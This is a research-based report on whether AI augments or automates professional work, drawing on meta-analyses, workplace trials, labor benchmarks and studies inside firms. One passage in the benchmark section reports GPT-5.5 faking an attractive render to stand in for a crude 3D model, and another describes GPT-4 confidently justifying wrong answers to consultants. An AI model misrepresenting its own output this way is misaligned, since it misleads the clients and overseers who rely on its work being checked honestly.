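M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two groups, and SD is the standard deviation of individual scores. J corrects for small samples and lowers the result by about 2% when each group has 20 people. If lower numbers are better, as with errors or minutes, the sign is flipped so that a positive g always means the first group did better.

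In the law firm, suppose the standard deviation is 12 contracts. The gain over the person alone is then 6/12, or about 0.5, and the synergy is −4/12, or about −0.33. The averages across real experiments happen to be close to this:

| | 2024 meta-analysis | October 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Gain over the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Together compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

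If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. Vaccaro and colleagues call this gain "human augmentation", but g measures only results, not how much of the work the person did.

The shortfall of 0.35 is larger than the 0.23 that the same three researchers found in 2024, but the evidence doesn't show that it has grown. The 95% confidence interval for the new shortfall runs from 0.18 to 0.52, which includes the old figure. The two analyses share almost no experiments, so the fact that both found a shortfall is more informative than the difference in its size. Generative AI is far more capable than the earlier systems, but people working with it still do worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone.

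#### Where people gain most

People gained far more from AI when it was better than them at the task. A person working with a much stronger AI can do far better than they would alone, even if the pair does worse than the AI would by itself. A large gain over the person alone in a two-group study may therefore come from a task where the case for keeping the person is weak. AI's lead over people was mostly in decision tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis, and the two were closer on creation tasks, such as writing.

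Synergy was higher when people and AI divided the work, which fits what Fügener and colleagues found with image classification. Gains over the person alone were also larger when they divided the work, and when the AI explained its answers. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, benefited less than other participants, so experiments that rely on them may understate what professionals would gain.

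These comparisons can suggest what to test next, but they can't establish causes, because experiments that divide the work may also differ from other experiments in their tasks or participants. Vaccaro and colleagues also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

#### How far to trust the shortfall

Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, come from studies that also tested AI working alone. The other 91% therefore can't show whether the person should stay on the task. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20, which is still statistically significant.

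Choosing the better of two measured averages as the benchmark also biases the result slightly against the pair. Suppose the lawyer alone and AI alone would both average 75 in the long run, and each group's average has a standard error of 2. In a typical trial, the higher of the two will be about 76 by chance. A pair that also averages 75 will then seem to fall short by about a point, or 0.09 on the scale of g. This could account for part of the shortfall when people and AI are evenly matched, but not when one is far ahead.

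Effect sizes based on speed also tend to count against synergy, even when human review is well worth the extra minutes. AI can draft a contract in seconds, so a person who reads the draft will almost always make the process slower.

The results also vary widely. About 94% of the variation in the synergy results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor forecast for any one firm. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over the person alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind the current ones. If AI alone has improved faster than people's ability to work with it, the shortfall could be larger today.

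The automated method seems to have worked reasonably well. A second AI system, from a different company, checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on titles and abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. But the samples were small, and two AI systems can miss the same errors.

### Trials with professionals

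del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put productivity gains from AI at 20–60% in controlled trials, including some with programmers, and at 15–30% in field experiments. Over 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple tasks. They call a task complex if it scores high on at least three of four features: how much knowledge it takes, how unclear its goal is, how far it depends on other tasks, and how much context it needs. By this standard, drafting a clause from clear instructions is probably simple, while advising a client on whether to settle is complex. The trials are therefore much better evidence about the first.

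Later experiments followed the design of a writing trial by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, published in *Science* in 2023. They gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks from their own fields, such as press releases and delicate emails, and gave half of the participants access to ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher.

Roughly two-thirds of the people who used ChatGPT in this trial reported handing in its first answer without editing it, so the trial is a less clear case of augmentation than it first appears. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call this behaviour "passive pasting" and note that it points towards automation. For those participants, the trial in effect compared a person alone with AI alone, apart from the few minutes spent copying the text. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because it used an early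 version of ChatGPT and tasks that needed little knowledge of a particular workplace.

#### Customer support

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a real workplace in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). A software company gave its customer-support staff an AI tool that suggested replies during chats with customers. Staff could use, change or ignore the suggestions. The company introduced the tool gradually, which let the researchers compare staff who already had it with those still waiting. This comparison is weaker than one based on random assignment, because managers may have had reasons for choosing who went first, but the sample was large, with 5,172 workers.

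Staff with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled workers got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. One explanation is that the model was trained on the company's past chats, including those of its best staff, so its suggestions gave newcomers methods that the best staff already used.

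The study also has some evidence on learning, which most trials lack. When the tool went down, staff who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it, apparently because they had picked up some of the skill themselves. This is good evidence that they had been doing more than copying the tool's replies.

The study had no group in which AI answered customers alone, so it can't show how much of the improvement depended on a person. This matters to the staff because a model that can suggest an expert's reply to a novice might also be able to send that reply directly to the customer. If it did, the staff would lose bargaining power in the way Brynjolfsson described in *The Turing Trap*.

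#### Consultants

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing good prompts. The trial had no group in which AI did the work alone.

One set of 18 tasks involved developing and launching a new product. Consultants with AI completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% higher. Consultants who scored below average on a preliminary task improved more than those who scored above it.

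Dell'Acqua and colleagues had designed another task so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. The consultants had to analyse a business using a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the figures in the spreadsheet were misleading without the notes. Those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it, so even the gain over the person alone was negative. Because the tasks had looked similar in difficulty, the researchers describe the frontier of AI's abilities as jagged. Current models may not fail at this task as the 2023 model did, but there is still a danger that people will trust a fluent wrong answer on tasks that AI can't do.

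The same research group later tested teamwork in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, with 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. The participants worked on real product-development problems, either alone or in pairs that combined commercial and technical staff, and either with or without AI. The quality of their solutions, compared with that of individuals without AI, was as follows:

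| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | baseline | +0.37 standard deviations |
| Pair | +0.24 standard deviations | +0.39 standard deviations |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. The table supports reading this as either augmentation of the individual or substitution for the colleague. Adding a second person raised average quality by 0.24 without AI but only 0.02 with it. Pairs with AI were still more likely than any other group to produce solutions in the top tenth, and in product development a single excellent idea can be worth more than many good ones. A manager who looked only at average quality could miss this benefit when deciding whether pairs were worth the salaries.

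### Job interviews without an interviewer

Few field trials have given AI a whole task. *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, describes one that did, with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, human recruiters then decided whom to hire after reviewing the interview and a test result.

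Applicants interviewed by AI received 12% more job offers. They were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to still be in it after 30 days. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI. Recruiters had expected AI interviews to lead to worse hires.

The AI seems to have drawn out more useful information, perhaps because it covered the relevant topics more consistently than busy recruiters did. The retention finding supports this explanation, because if the extra offers had come from the AI making weak candidates look better than they were, more of the new staff would probably have left early.

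AI conducted the interviews alone and people made the hiring decisions, so the interview was automated but AI and people still shared the hiring process as a whole. JP Morgan Chase divided its hiring similarly. Jabarian and Henkel didn't test an AI that also made the decision, or a recruiter who interviewed with AI's help, so their trial can't show whether either would have done even better. Entry-level support jobs are also easier to interview for than, say, a law firm partnership, where applicants might care much more about who interviews them.

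### AI alone on professional projects

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, supply some of the evidence missing from workplace trials about how AI performs alone. Two benchmarks released in the autumn of 2025 compare AI's output with work by paid professionals, and their initial results were very different.

OpenAI's GDPval covers tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and accounting. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks and did the work themselves, and other professionals compared their work with the AI's without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI had reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2, and newer models have probably scored higher.

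The other benchmark, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), has 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, who supplied the client's brief, the files and the finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. Trained evaluators judge whether the AI's version satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. At launch, the best system scored 2.5%, or about six projects.

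| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November result comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also reports scores of 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. With about 240 projects, a score near 40% has a standard error of roughly three percentage points. Sampling error could therefore explain the half-point gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but not Fable 5.2's lead over both.

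Some of the rise comes from better testing conditions rather than better models. Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations, reports on its *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard that the original tests had a limit of $30 per project. By July the limit was $150 for Fable 5, each project could run for up to 24 hours, and a separate AI critic reviewed the work and returned it for improvement. A real client could use the same methods, so this part of the rise is still a gain in what AI can do.

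#### Why the two benchmarks disagree

GDPval provides the necessary background and mostly requires a single document, spreadsheet or presentation. The Remote Labor Index requires everything a client ordered, such as an animated advertisement timed to a voiceover, or a floor plan with furniture layouts and realistic images of the new bathroom. One missing or broken file can make the whole project fail. In the early tests, according to Scale Labs, 35.7% of failed projects were incomplete, 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt files, and 45.6% were of poor quality. A project could fail in more than one way.

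The Remote Labor Index also covers different fields from GDPval, with a lot of design, video, audio and 3D work and relatively little of the writing and coding at which AI is strongest. Both benchmarks test AI alone, so the contrast that Mazeika and colleagues draw between them is too simple. They read the high scores on GDPval as a sign that AI has great potential for augmentation, and their own low scores as a measure of how far it can automate whole projects. But if a model writes a legal memo as well as a lawyer, that shows it could automate the memo, though not that it could run the case.

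For a junior lawyer, GDPval is therefore more relevant to the drafting, and neither benchmark is much use for assessing the interviews and the advice. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reach a similar conclusion about both benchmarks and a third, APEX-Agents. They expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job. For example, the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client, and clients often don't know what they want until they see the first version.

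The scores also depend on what counts as success. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had AI do regular work from their own research organisation, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Yet in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including two newer ones, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. Both results can be true because a research plan can satisfy most of a checklist and still have a flaw that makes it useless. Mazeika and colleagues dropped checklists because they found that designs could meet each criterion and still look unprofessional.

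The Remote Labor Index grades AI work pass or fail against a freelancer's finished work that had already succeeded. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes fall short of that standard too, so human-level performance is below 100%, and the AI score of 41.3% is probably closer to human level than it looks. To measure the gap, the evaluators would have to give some of the projects to other freelancers and judge their work in the same way.

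AI seems to be improving fairly evenly across text-based tasks. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on over 6,000 tasks derived from O*NET. They found gradual improvement across the whole range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of them. If that continues, professionals should have some warning before AI overtakes them at a particular task, provided someone keeps testing AI without human help.

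#### When to try AI first

A client doesn't know in advance which projects AI will complete. One measure in the Remote Labor Index calculates how much cheaper all the projects would be if each went to the cheapest method that succeeds, which treats failed attempts by AI as free. In practice, the client pays for the attempt and for someone to check it, and then pays a freelancer if the work isn't good enough:

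Expected cost = a + k + (1 − p) × H

Here a is the cost of the AI attempt, k the cost of checking it, p the chance of success and H the freelancer's price. Trying AI first saves money only if a + k is less than p × H. For the median project, at $200, the best system's score sets this limit:

| Automation rate | Most the client should spend on the attempt and the check |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | $5 |
| 15.8% | $32 |
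| 41.3% | $83 |

A year ago, the AI's attempt would hardly have been worth checking. Now $83 might cover both the attempt and an hour of an expert's time, but not if the attempt costs close to the $150 allowed for Fable 5. For a project at the average price of $633, the limit is $261. Both limits assume the same success rate, which is reasonable because the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that took people longer.

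Checking AI's work is hard to automate. The Center built an AI judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on earlier models' work matched those of human evaluators. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.25%. A client would therefore have rejected at least about two-thirds of the projects the judge approved. In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude and malformed. Anyone who opened the 3D model in the right program would have noticed, but AI systems are still weak at operating such programs. The person who checks the work therefore still contributes something, even when AI has done all the rest.

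A rejected project can also be a useful start. When a client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, Fable 5 produced a far better version than earlier AI models had, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude, so the project counts as a failure of automation. A jeweller might be able to fix the prongs in an hour, or might find it quicker to start again. The benchmark can't show which, because it has no group of freelancers working with AI. Giving freelancers the rejected files and timing the repairs would be a cheap way to add one.

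## Following the work inside firms

Researchers decide who does each step in an experiment, but in a firm managers and staff decide, and they can change the arrangement later. Researchers who follow the work after AI arrives can see who drafts, who checks, who is responsible for mistakes, and what people do with the time they save. Exposure scores don't capture any of this, and chat records capture only fragments. But studies inside firms are slow, cover few cases and require firms that are willing to be observed.

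### From doing the work to checking it

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers at MIT interviewed the people in charge of AI at more than twenty companies. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) describes how those companies tried out generative AI and how people's roles changed.

The researchers chose four industry groups as a cross-section of the economy: healthcare and life sciences; retail; manufacturing; and finance, insurance and real estate. They planned a small sample, but it grew because more firms than expected were eager to take part, so the companies were largely self-selected. Most were large, established leaders in their industries, and the researchers often spoke to managers rather than to the staff whose jobs had changed. Firms that had dropped AI in frustration, or had quietly used it to cut jobs, would probably have been less keen to join.

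The companies mostly used AI on three kinds of problem. In the "bottleneck" problem, experts lose time to frequent, nearly routine tasks. In the "cafeteria" problem, somebody has to collect knowledge from colleagues across the firm, traditionally by finding them at lunch. In the "learning curve" problem, newcomers need years to get good at something. Some examples:

| Work | Before AI | With AI | Who checks |
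|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' messages at Mass General Brigham, a hospital network | Doctor or nurse writes the reply | AI drafts it | Doctor or nurse |
| Drug-approval documents at Bristol Myers Squibb | Staff collect material from many experts | AI drafts sections from internal documents | An expert in what regulators want |
| Proposals to clients at MFS, an investment firm | Staff collect answers from across the firm | AI drafts from text the firm has already approved | The proposals team |
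| Document review in law | Lawyer searches for similar clauses | AI finds and extracts them | Lawyer |

In each row, a person moves from doing the task to supervising it. Armstrong and Shah compare this with pilots and control-room operators, who have supervised automated systems for decades. Some supervisory jobs are interesting and well paid, but others, such as minding machines in a factory, often pay less and are hard to fill. A lawyer who spends the day approving clauses could end up in either kind of job.

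The new role also changes who is qualified. Someone who has never prepared an approval document can't tell whether the AI's draft is good, so the tools for bottleneck and cafeteria problems tend to suit experienced staff, while the learning-curve tools help novices more. One financial firm worried that its teams had been collaborating less since they started using AI. People learn what their colleagues know by walking over to ask them, even though this is slow.

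Armstrong and Shah saw no significant layoffs linked to these tools, and most changes were gradual. They point out that one would expect gradual change in large, old firms, and that a new competitor organised around AI might look very different.

Armstrong and Shah have better evidence on how firms divided the work than on whether it went well. Many of the accounts describe what companies hoped to achieve. Bristol Myers Squibb, for example, wanted to cut the time for an approval application from about six months to three or four. The companies had trouble measuring results. They first counted users, then hours saved, and after about a year their finance departments wanted to see a return. Armstrong and Shah found no company with a method for valuing tools that employees used however they liked, and one manufacturer had stopped trying to measure productivity gains from AI.

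The timing of a researcher's visit also affects what they find. At an insurer given the pseudonym Lambda, people proposed more than 300 uses of AI in 2023, and about 30 went live. A researcher who visited early would have heard mostly about uses that were never put into practice. An early visit could also lead a researcher to dismiss a tool too soon. Bristol Myers Squibb was ready to shelve its document tool before an internal programme gave the team repeated two-week rounds to improve it.

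The uses that lasted tended to address a problem the firm had already been trying to solve, and they rarely relied on generative AI alone. For example, a technology company used a language model to sort customers' questions but used older, rule-based software to answer them, because nobody could predict exactly what the model would write.

### Whether anyone is really checking

Two departments can both have an expert "review" the AI's output and mean quite different things by it, so researchers have to watch the expert work to learn what the review involves. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. Over ten months, they observed for more than 500 hours and recorded over 1,000 cases. The departments used AI to help detect lung and breast cancer and estimate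 children's bone age. The tools were image classifiers, an older technology than generative AI.

In all three departments, radiologists formed their own opinion and then clicked to see the AI's result. It often differed from theirs and came without reasons. So the lung specialists went back to the scan. They zoomed in on the spot the AI had marked, changed the contrast and compared older images until they could either explain the mark or reject it. One of them, faced with three marks he hadn't expected, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. The checking took extra time, which they thought worthwhile.

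The breast and bone-age specialists, by contrast, mostly ignored the AI's result or accepted it without much thought. Lebovitz and colleagues call this unengaged "augmentation" (their quotation marks).

The software's log would look the same in all three departments, since everyone opened the results. But a radiologist who ignores the AI is working alone, and when a radiologist accepts its answer unexamined, the work is close to automated, even though a doctor still signs the diagnosis. Only the lung department clearly fits the definition of augmentation as shared work. Lebovitz and colleagues studied how radiologists reached their judgements, not whether those judgements were right, so the study doesn't show that the lung department's diagnoses were better.

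Current models can give reasons, which might seem to solve the problem. The evidence from consultants is less reassuring. In *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators* (2025), Steven Randazzo and colleagues examined nearly 5,000 interactions between GPT-4 and 244 consultants, and sorted the consultants by how they had worked. Fortune (2026) gives the main results, with shares that add up to 101% because of rounding:

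| Way of working | Share of consultants | Result | Skills gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cyborgs" blended their work with the AI's throughout | 60% | Persuasive, but the AI sometimes talked them into wrong answers | Using AI |
| "Centaurs" kept control of the analysis and used AI for chosen parts | 14% | Most accurate, and persuasive | Their own field |
| "Self-automators" handed the work over | 27% | Fastest, but less persuasive | None |

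Some cyborgs asked the AI to check its own answer, as a training course would recommend. The AI produced a confident justification of the wrong answer, and they believed it. A long exchange between a person and an AI can therefore leave the person with the AI's mistake, even though a study of usage records would count the exchange as augmentation.

The consultants chose how to work, so the table can't show that splitting the task causes better answers. The best analysts may also have preferred to keep control. The table does show how much variety a single average can hide. Katherine Kellogg, one of the researchers, suggests in an MIT Sloan article that firms could display how uncertain the AI's answers are, or have staff answer a few questions before starting a conversation with it.

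People usually remain responsible for their work however they do it. One of the lung radiologists said she couldn't trust the machine that much because "you're still responsible". Office workers are often less accountable. Armstrong and Shah warn that an employee can use AI to produce impressive work with errors in it, and that colleagues are unlikely to challenge the work or trace the errors back. They suggest random checks, like the extra screenings at airports. Counting how often a reviewer changes the AI's drafts isn't enough to show whether they review carefully, because a reviewer who changes nothing may be careless or may be looking at good drafts. Planting a few errors in the drafts would show which is the case.

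Another answer is to stop having people and AI look at the same case. The cardiologist Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar think radiology is stuck "between distrust and dependence" and would give each its own role, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* lists three versions: AI prepares the background and the radiologist interprets the scan; the radiologist leads and AI drafts the report; or AI handles routine cases alone and passes difficult ones to the radiologist. The last version automates whole cases, which is similar to what the results of Fügener and colleagues' image experiment would support.

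### Where the saved time goes

Few people keep track of what they do with an hour they have saved, so software can measure this better than interviews can. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which builds AI into Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs. The trial covered 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half of them got Copilot for six months between September 2023 and October 2024, and Microsoft's programs recorded how long everyone spent on each activity.

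Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. The results were:

| Weekly measure | Average effect of getting Copilot | Estimated effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 1.3 hours less | 3.6 hours less |
| Blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 1.4 hours more | 4.0 hours more |
| Email outside working hours | 0.3 hours less | 0.8 hours less |
| Time in meetings | No clear change | No clear change |
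| Documents completed | No clear change | No clear change |

"Regular" users are those who used Copilot in at least half the weeks. The left-hand figures are direct comparisons of the randomly assigned groups. The right-hand figures rest on the assumption that only regular users saved time, so they are too high if occasional users also saved some.

People with Copilot answered about as many email conversations as before, so they weren't just neglecting their inboxes. People who used Copilot regularly finished co-authored documents about three days, or a quarter, sooner than usual, but documents without co-authors showed no such gain.

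Workers used Copilot more in meetings than anywhere else, mostly for summaries, but their meetings took as long as before. Dillon and colleagues think the reason is coordination. Workers can change how they handle email on their own, but a shorter meeting needs everyone's agreement, and for the median worker with Copilot, only about 12% of close colleagues had it too. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) also raises the possibility that better notes make meetings more useful, so people move more work into them. The trial found little change in the kinds of meetings people attended, which favours the first explanation.

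The trial doesn't show whether workers used the time they saved on email for careful analysis or for chatting with colleagues. Blocks of time without email grow almost automatically when people spend less time on email, and Microsoft's researchers couldn't see the content of anyone's work or measure its quality. Six months of using the 2023 and 2024 versions of Copilot didn't lead people in the trial to take on more documents or different responsibilities.

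How much people used Copilot depended more on their firm than on their earlier work habits. The average worker used it in 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. The results of the MIT study, and of every other study of a few firms, can therefore depend heavily on which firms were chosen.

Saved time can also turn into more work. Hamilton's *Has AI at Work Freed Up Your Time* describes research from the University of California, Berkeley, that followed 200 workers at an American technology company for eight months. The workers took on a wider range of tasks, did more things at once and worked beyond their original roles. The researchers doubted that people could keep up the pace. The study covers only one company, in an industry known for long hours, but it found changes that would not appear in payroll data.

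### How the order of steps changes the answer

Firms that could give AI nearly every step of a job often give it only some. One explanation is the effort of checking AI's work. Demirer and colleagues express this mathematically in a model of chains, in which AI runs several consecutive steps and a person checks only the last result.

Suppose the junior lawyer prepares a contract in four steps. The figures are invented.

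| Step | Minutes by hand | Minutes to instruct AI and check one attempt | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find precedents | 20 | 15 | 90% |
| Settle the client's priorities | 30 | 15 | 20% |
| Draft the clauses | 20 | 15 | 90% |
| Decide which risks to accept | 30 | 15 | 20% |

By hand, the contract takes 100 minutes. If AI does a step and the attempt fails, the lawyer tries again until it works, so the expected time is:

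Expected minutes = minutes to check the last step / chance that every step in the chain succeeds

For a single step such as finding precedents, that gives 15 / 0.9 = 16.7 minutes, a little less than 20. For the client's priorities, it gives 15 / 0.2 = 75 minutes, much more than 30. With the steps in the order shown, the lawyer should therefore use AI for the precedents and the drafting, check each separately, and do the rest by hand. The contract then takes 93.3 minutes.

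Now let the lawyer talk to the client first. The search and the drafting are next to each other, so AI can find the precedents and go straight on to the draft, with one check at the end. The two steps together take 15 / (0.9 × 0.9) = 18.5 minutes:

| Order | AI's two steps | Lawyer's two steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedents, priorities, draft, risks | 33.3 | 60 | 93.3 minutes |
| Priorities, precedents, draft, risks | 18.5 | 60 | 78.5 minutes |

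The time saved compared with working by hand rises from 7 minutes to 21, even though the AI and the steps are the same. In the original order, the lawyer checks both of the AI's results, so both steps count as augmented. In the new order, nobody looks at the precedents before the AI uses them, so Demirer and colleagues would call that step automated. An exposure score would be identical for both orders. In Demirer and colleagues' own four-step example, even whether the firm uses AI at all depends on the order.

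A chain can also include a step that people do better. In another of their examples, AI succeeds at the middle step of three only 30% of the time, and a person would do that step in less time. Yet assigning each step to whoever does it faster takes 35.4 units of time, while letting AI run all three takes 15.6, because giving the middle step to a person would break the chain. AI fails at the full chain on about three attempts in four, but each attempt takes only four units to check.

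That result depends on generous assumptions. The final check has to reveal every earlier failure, and a second attempt has to be as likely to succeed as the first, but a model that gets a client's business wrong will probably get it wrong again. The result also assumes that the final check takes no longer for a longer chain. That is doubtful in law, where a draft can look sound but rely on a case that doesn't exist. In the lawyer's example, the chain stops being worthwhile if reviewing the draft and its precedents takes 27 minutes instead of 15.

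The model also explains why better AI may change little for a while and then a lot. In an example with one easy and one hard step, the firm doesn't use AI until the AI succeeds at the easy step half the time. The firm then uses AI for that step alone until the success rate reaches about 92%, when chaining the two steps becomes worthwhile. Someone who studied the firm at 90% would see stable augmentation and might expect it to last.

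Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in real data by combining lists of tasks with records of Claude use. The steps that people used AI for clustered more than chance would predict, though the average run was only 1.45 steps long. In comparisons that adjusted for differences between kinds of work, a step was about four to six percentage points more likely to involve AI if the step next to it did. People used AI for fewer of the steps it could do when those steps were scattered, but this pattern was clear only in a catalogue of business processes, not across O*NET occupations.

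These are correlations, and O*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so Demirer and colleagues used a language model to guess the order. They also had to count automated and augmented use together. Their tests support the idea that people hand neighbouring steps to AI together, but confirming that people skip the checks in between would require watching them work.

### When the last gains in accuracy cost too much

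Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, give a different reason for automating only part of the work. Making a model more accurate takes more data, more computing or a larger model, and each further gain costs more than the one before. Each gain also saves less labour, because less work is left to automate. At some point the next gain would cost more than it saves, so the firm leaves the remaining work to people.

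Suppose a firm spends $200,000 a year on people who sort documents, and the cost of the AI triples each time the work left to them is halved. These figures are also invented, and the example assumes that the AI's accuracy equals the share of work it takes over. Li and colleagues use a more careful conversion, based on how much uncertainty the AI leaves for a person to resolve.

| Share of the work AI does | Cost of AI | Cost of remaining labour | Total for one firm | Total per firm if 100 firms share the AI |
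|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $5,000 | $40,000 | $45,000 | $40,050 |
| 90% | $15,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 | $20,150 |
| 95% | $45,000 | $10,000 | $55,000 | $10,450 |
| 97.5% | $135,000 | $5,000 | $140,000 | $6,350 |

A firm that builds its own system should stop at 90%, since going to 95% would cost another $30,000 and save only $10,000. If a hundred firms share the system, they should go to at least 97.5%.

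Li and colleagues applied their model to computer vision, which has good data on the cost of accuracy. They covered 420 tasks in 263 occupations and surveyed 3,778 experts, partly to find out how accurate the work has to be. For firms acting alone, AI was worth its cost for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share rose sharply when the whole economy could use the same system.

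They conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. The 11% figure probably doesn't apply to lawyers, though.

Most professional work with text now uses general models with millions of users, so the right-hand column is closer to this situation. Li and colleagues expect the share to be considerably larger once language models are included.

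"Partial automation" can also describe very different cases, such as a lawyer who does half the work and one who does a fortieth of it. If augmentation means that the person keeps a real part in the task, the second lawyer's task is automated for most purposes, even though the firm never automates all of it.

### What the remaining work is worth

A smaller part of the job can still be valuable. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans examines when that would be good news in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. He draws on work with Avi Goldfarb that adapts Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model of production, in which one weak step lowers the value of everything else.

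Suppose a legal case has three essential tasks, and its value is the product of their quality:

Value = q₁ × q₂ × q₃

The lawyer has six hours for three tasks. Two hours on a task gives a quality of 0.8, and three hours gives 0.9. Working alone, the lawyer spends two hours on each task, and the case is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51. If AI takes over the document review at the same quality of 0.8, the lawyer can spend three hours on each of the other two tasks, and the value rises by 27% to 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.65. Even an AI with a quality of 0.65 would raise the value to 0.53.

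Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. It starts with automating a task and can look like augmenting the job. The lawyer's attention to strategy matters more, which could justify higher pay.

All of this depends on the firm letting the lawyer keep the six hours. If it assigns four hours to the case instead, the lawyer spends two hours on each remaining task, the quality doesn't change, and the firm can handle the same cases with a third fewer lawyer hours. The Copilot trial is at best a partial test, because workers got longer stretches without email but nobody measured whether they did better work in them. A stronger test would record the hours people spend on each remaining task before and after the firm adopts AI, and have someone grade the work without knowing which period it came from.

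The firm may also change which tasks make up a job. If AI reads the scans, a hospital could combine consulting with other doctors and supervising the AI into one broad role, or it could give the consulting to a senior radiologist and the supervision to a specialist. A study that holds the job description fixed would miss such changes.

Gans adds that as AI takes over more of the surrounding tasks, the last task left to a worker can become more valuable. But once the firm can credibly threaten to automate that task too, it has an alternative to the worker, and the effect on wages becomes much harder to predict.

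## Reading job adverts and freelance contracts

A law firm that uses AI to search its records will probably stop asking applicants for search skills. It may also advertise for fewer junior lawyers, or for more if lower fees bring in clients. Job adverts are public, so researchers can track both changes across hundreds of millions of vacancies without any firm's permission.

If AI is a substitute for a kind of worker, employers should post fewer adverts and list fewer skills. If it is a complement, they should post more adverts or ask for new skills. The two signs don't always go together, because the number of adverts reflects demand for the worker, while the list of skills is a clue to who does which task:

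| Change in the firm's adverts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fewer adverts, search skills dropped | AI took over the search, and the firm needs fewer lawyers |
| More adverts, search skills dropped | AI took over the search, and lower fees brought in clients |
| Fewer adverts, AI skills added | Lawyers work with AI, and fewer of them are enough |
| More adverts, AI skills added | Lawyers work with AI, and the firm wants more of them |

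### Two scores for each occupation

Wilbur Chen, Suraj Srinivasan and Saleh Zakerinia tested these predictions in *Displacement or Complementarity?*, a working paper first released in December 2024. SUFE's *Enhance or Eliminate?* (2026), a Shanghai university's repost of Harvard Business School's article on the study, outlines the method:

1. ChatGPT judged whether generative AI could automate each of more than 19,000 tasks in over 900 occupations.
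2. The researchers used these judgements to score each occupation for automation. They also built an augmentation score from its shares of exposed and unexposed tasks.
3. They collected adverts for nearly all US vacancies from 2019 to March 2025.
4. They looked at how the adverts changed after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

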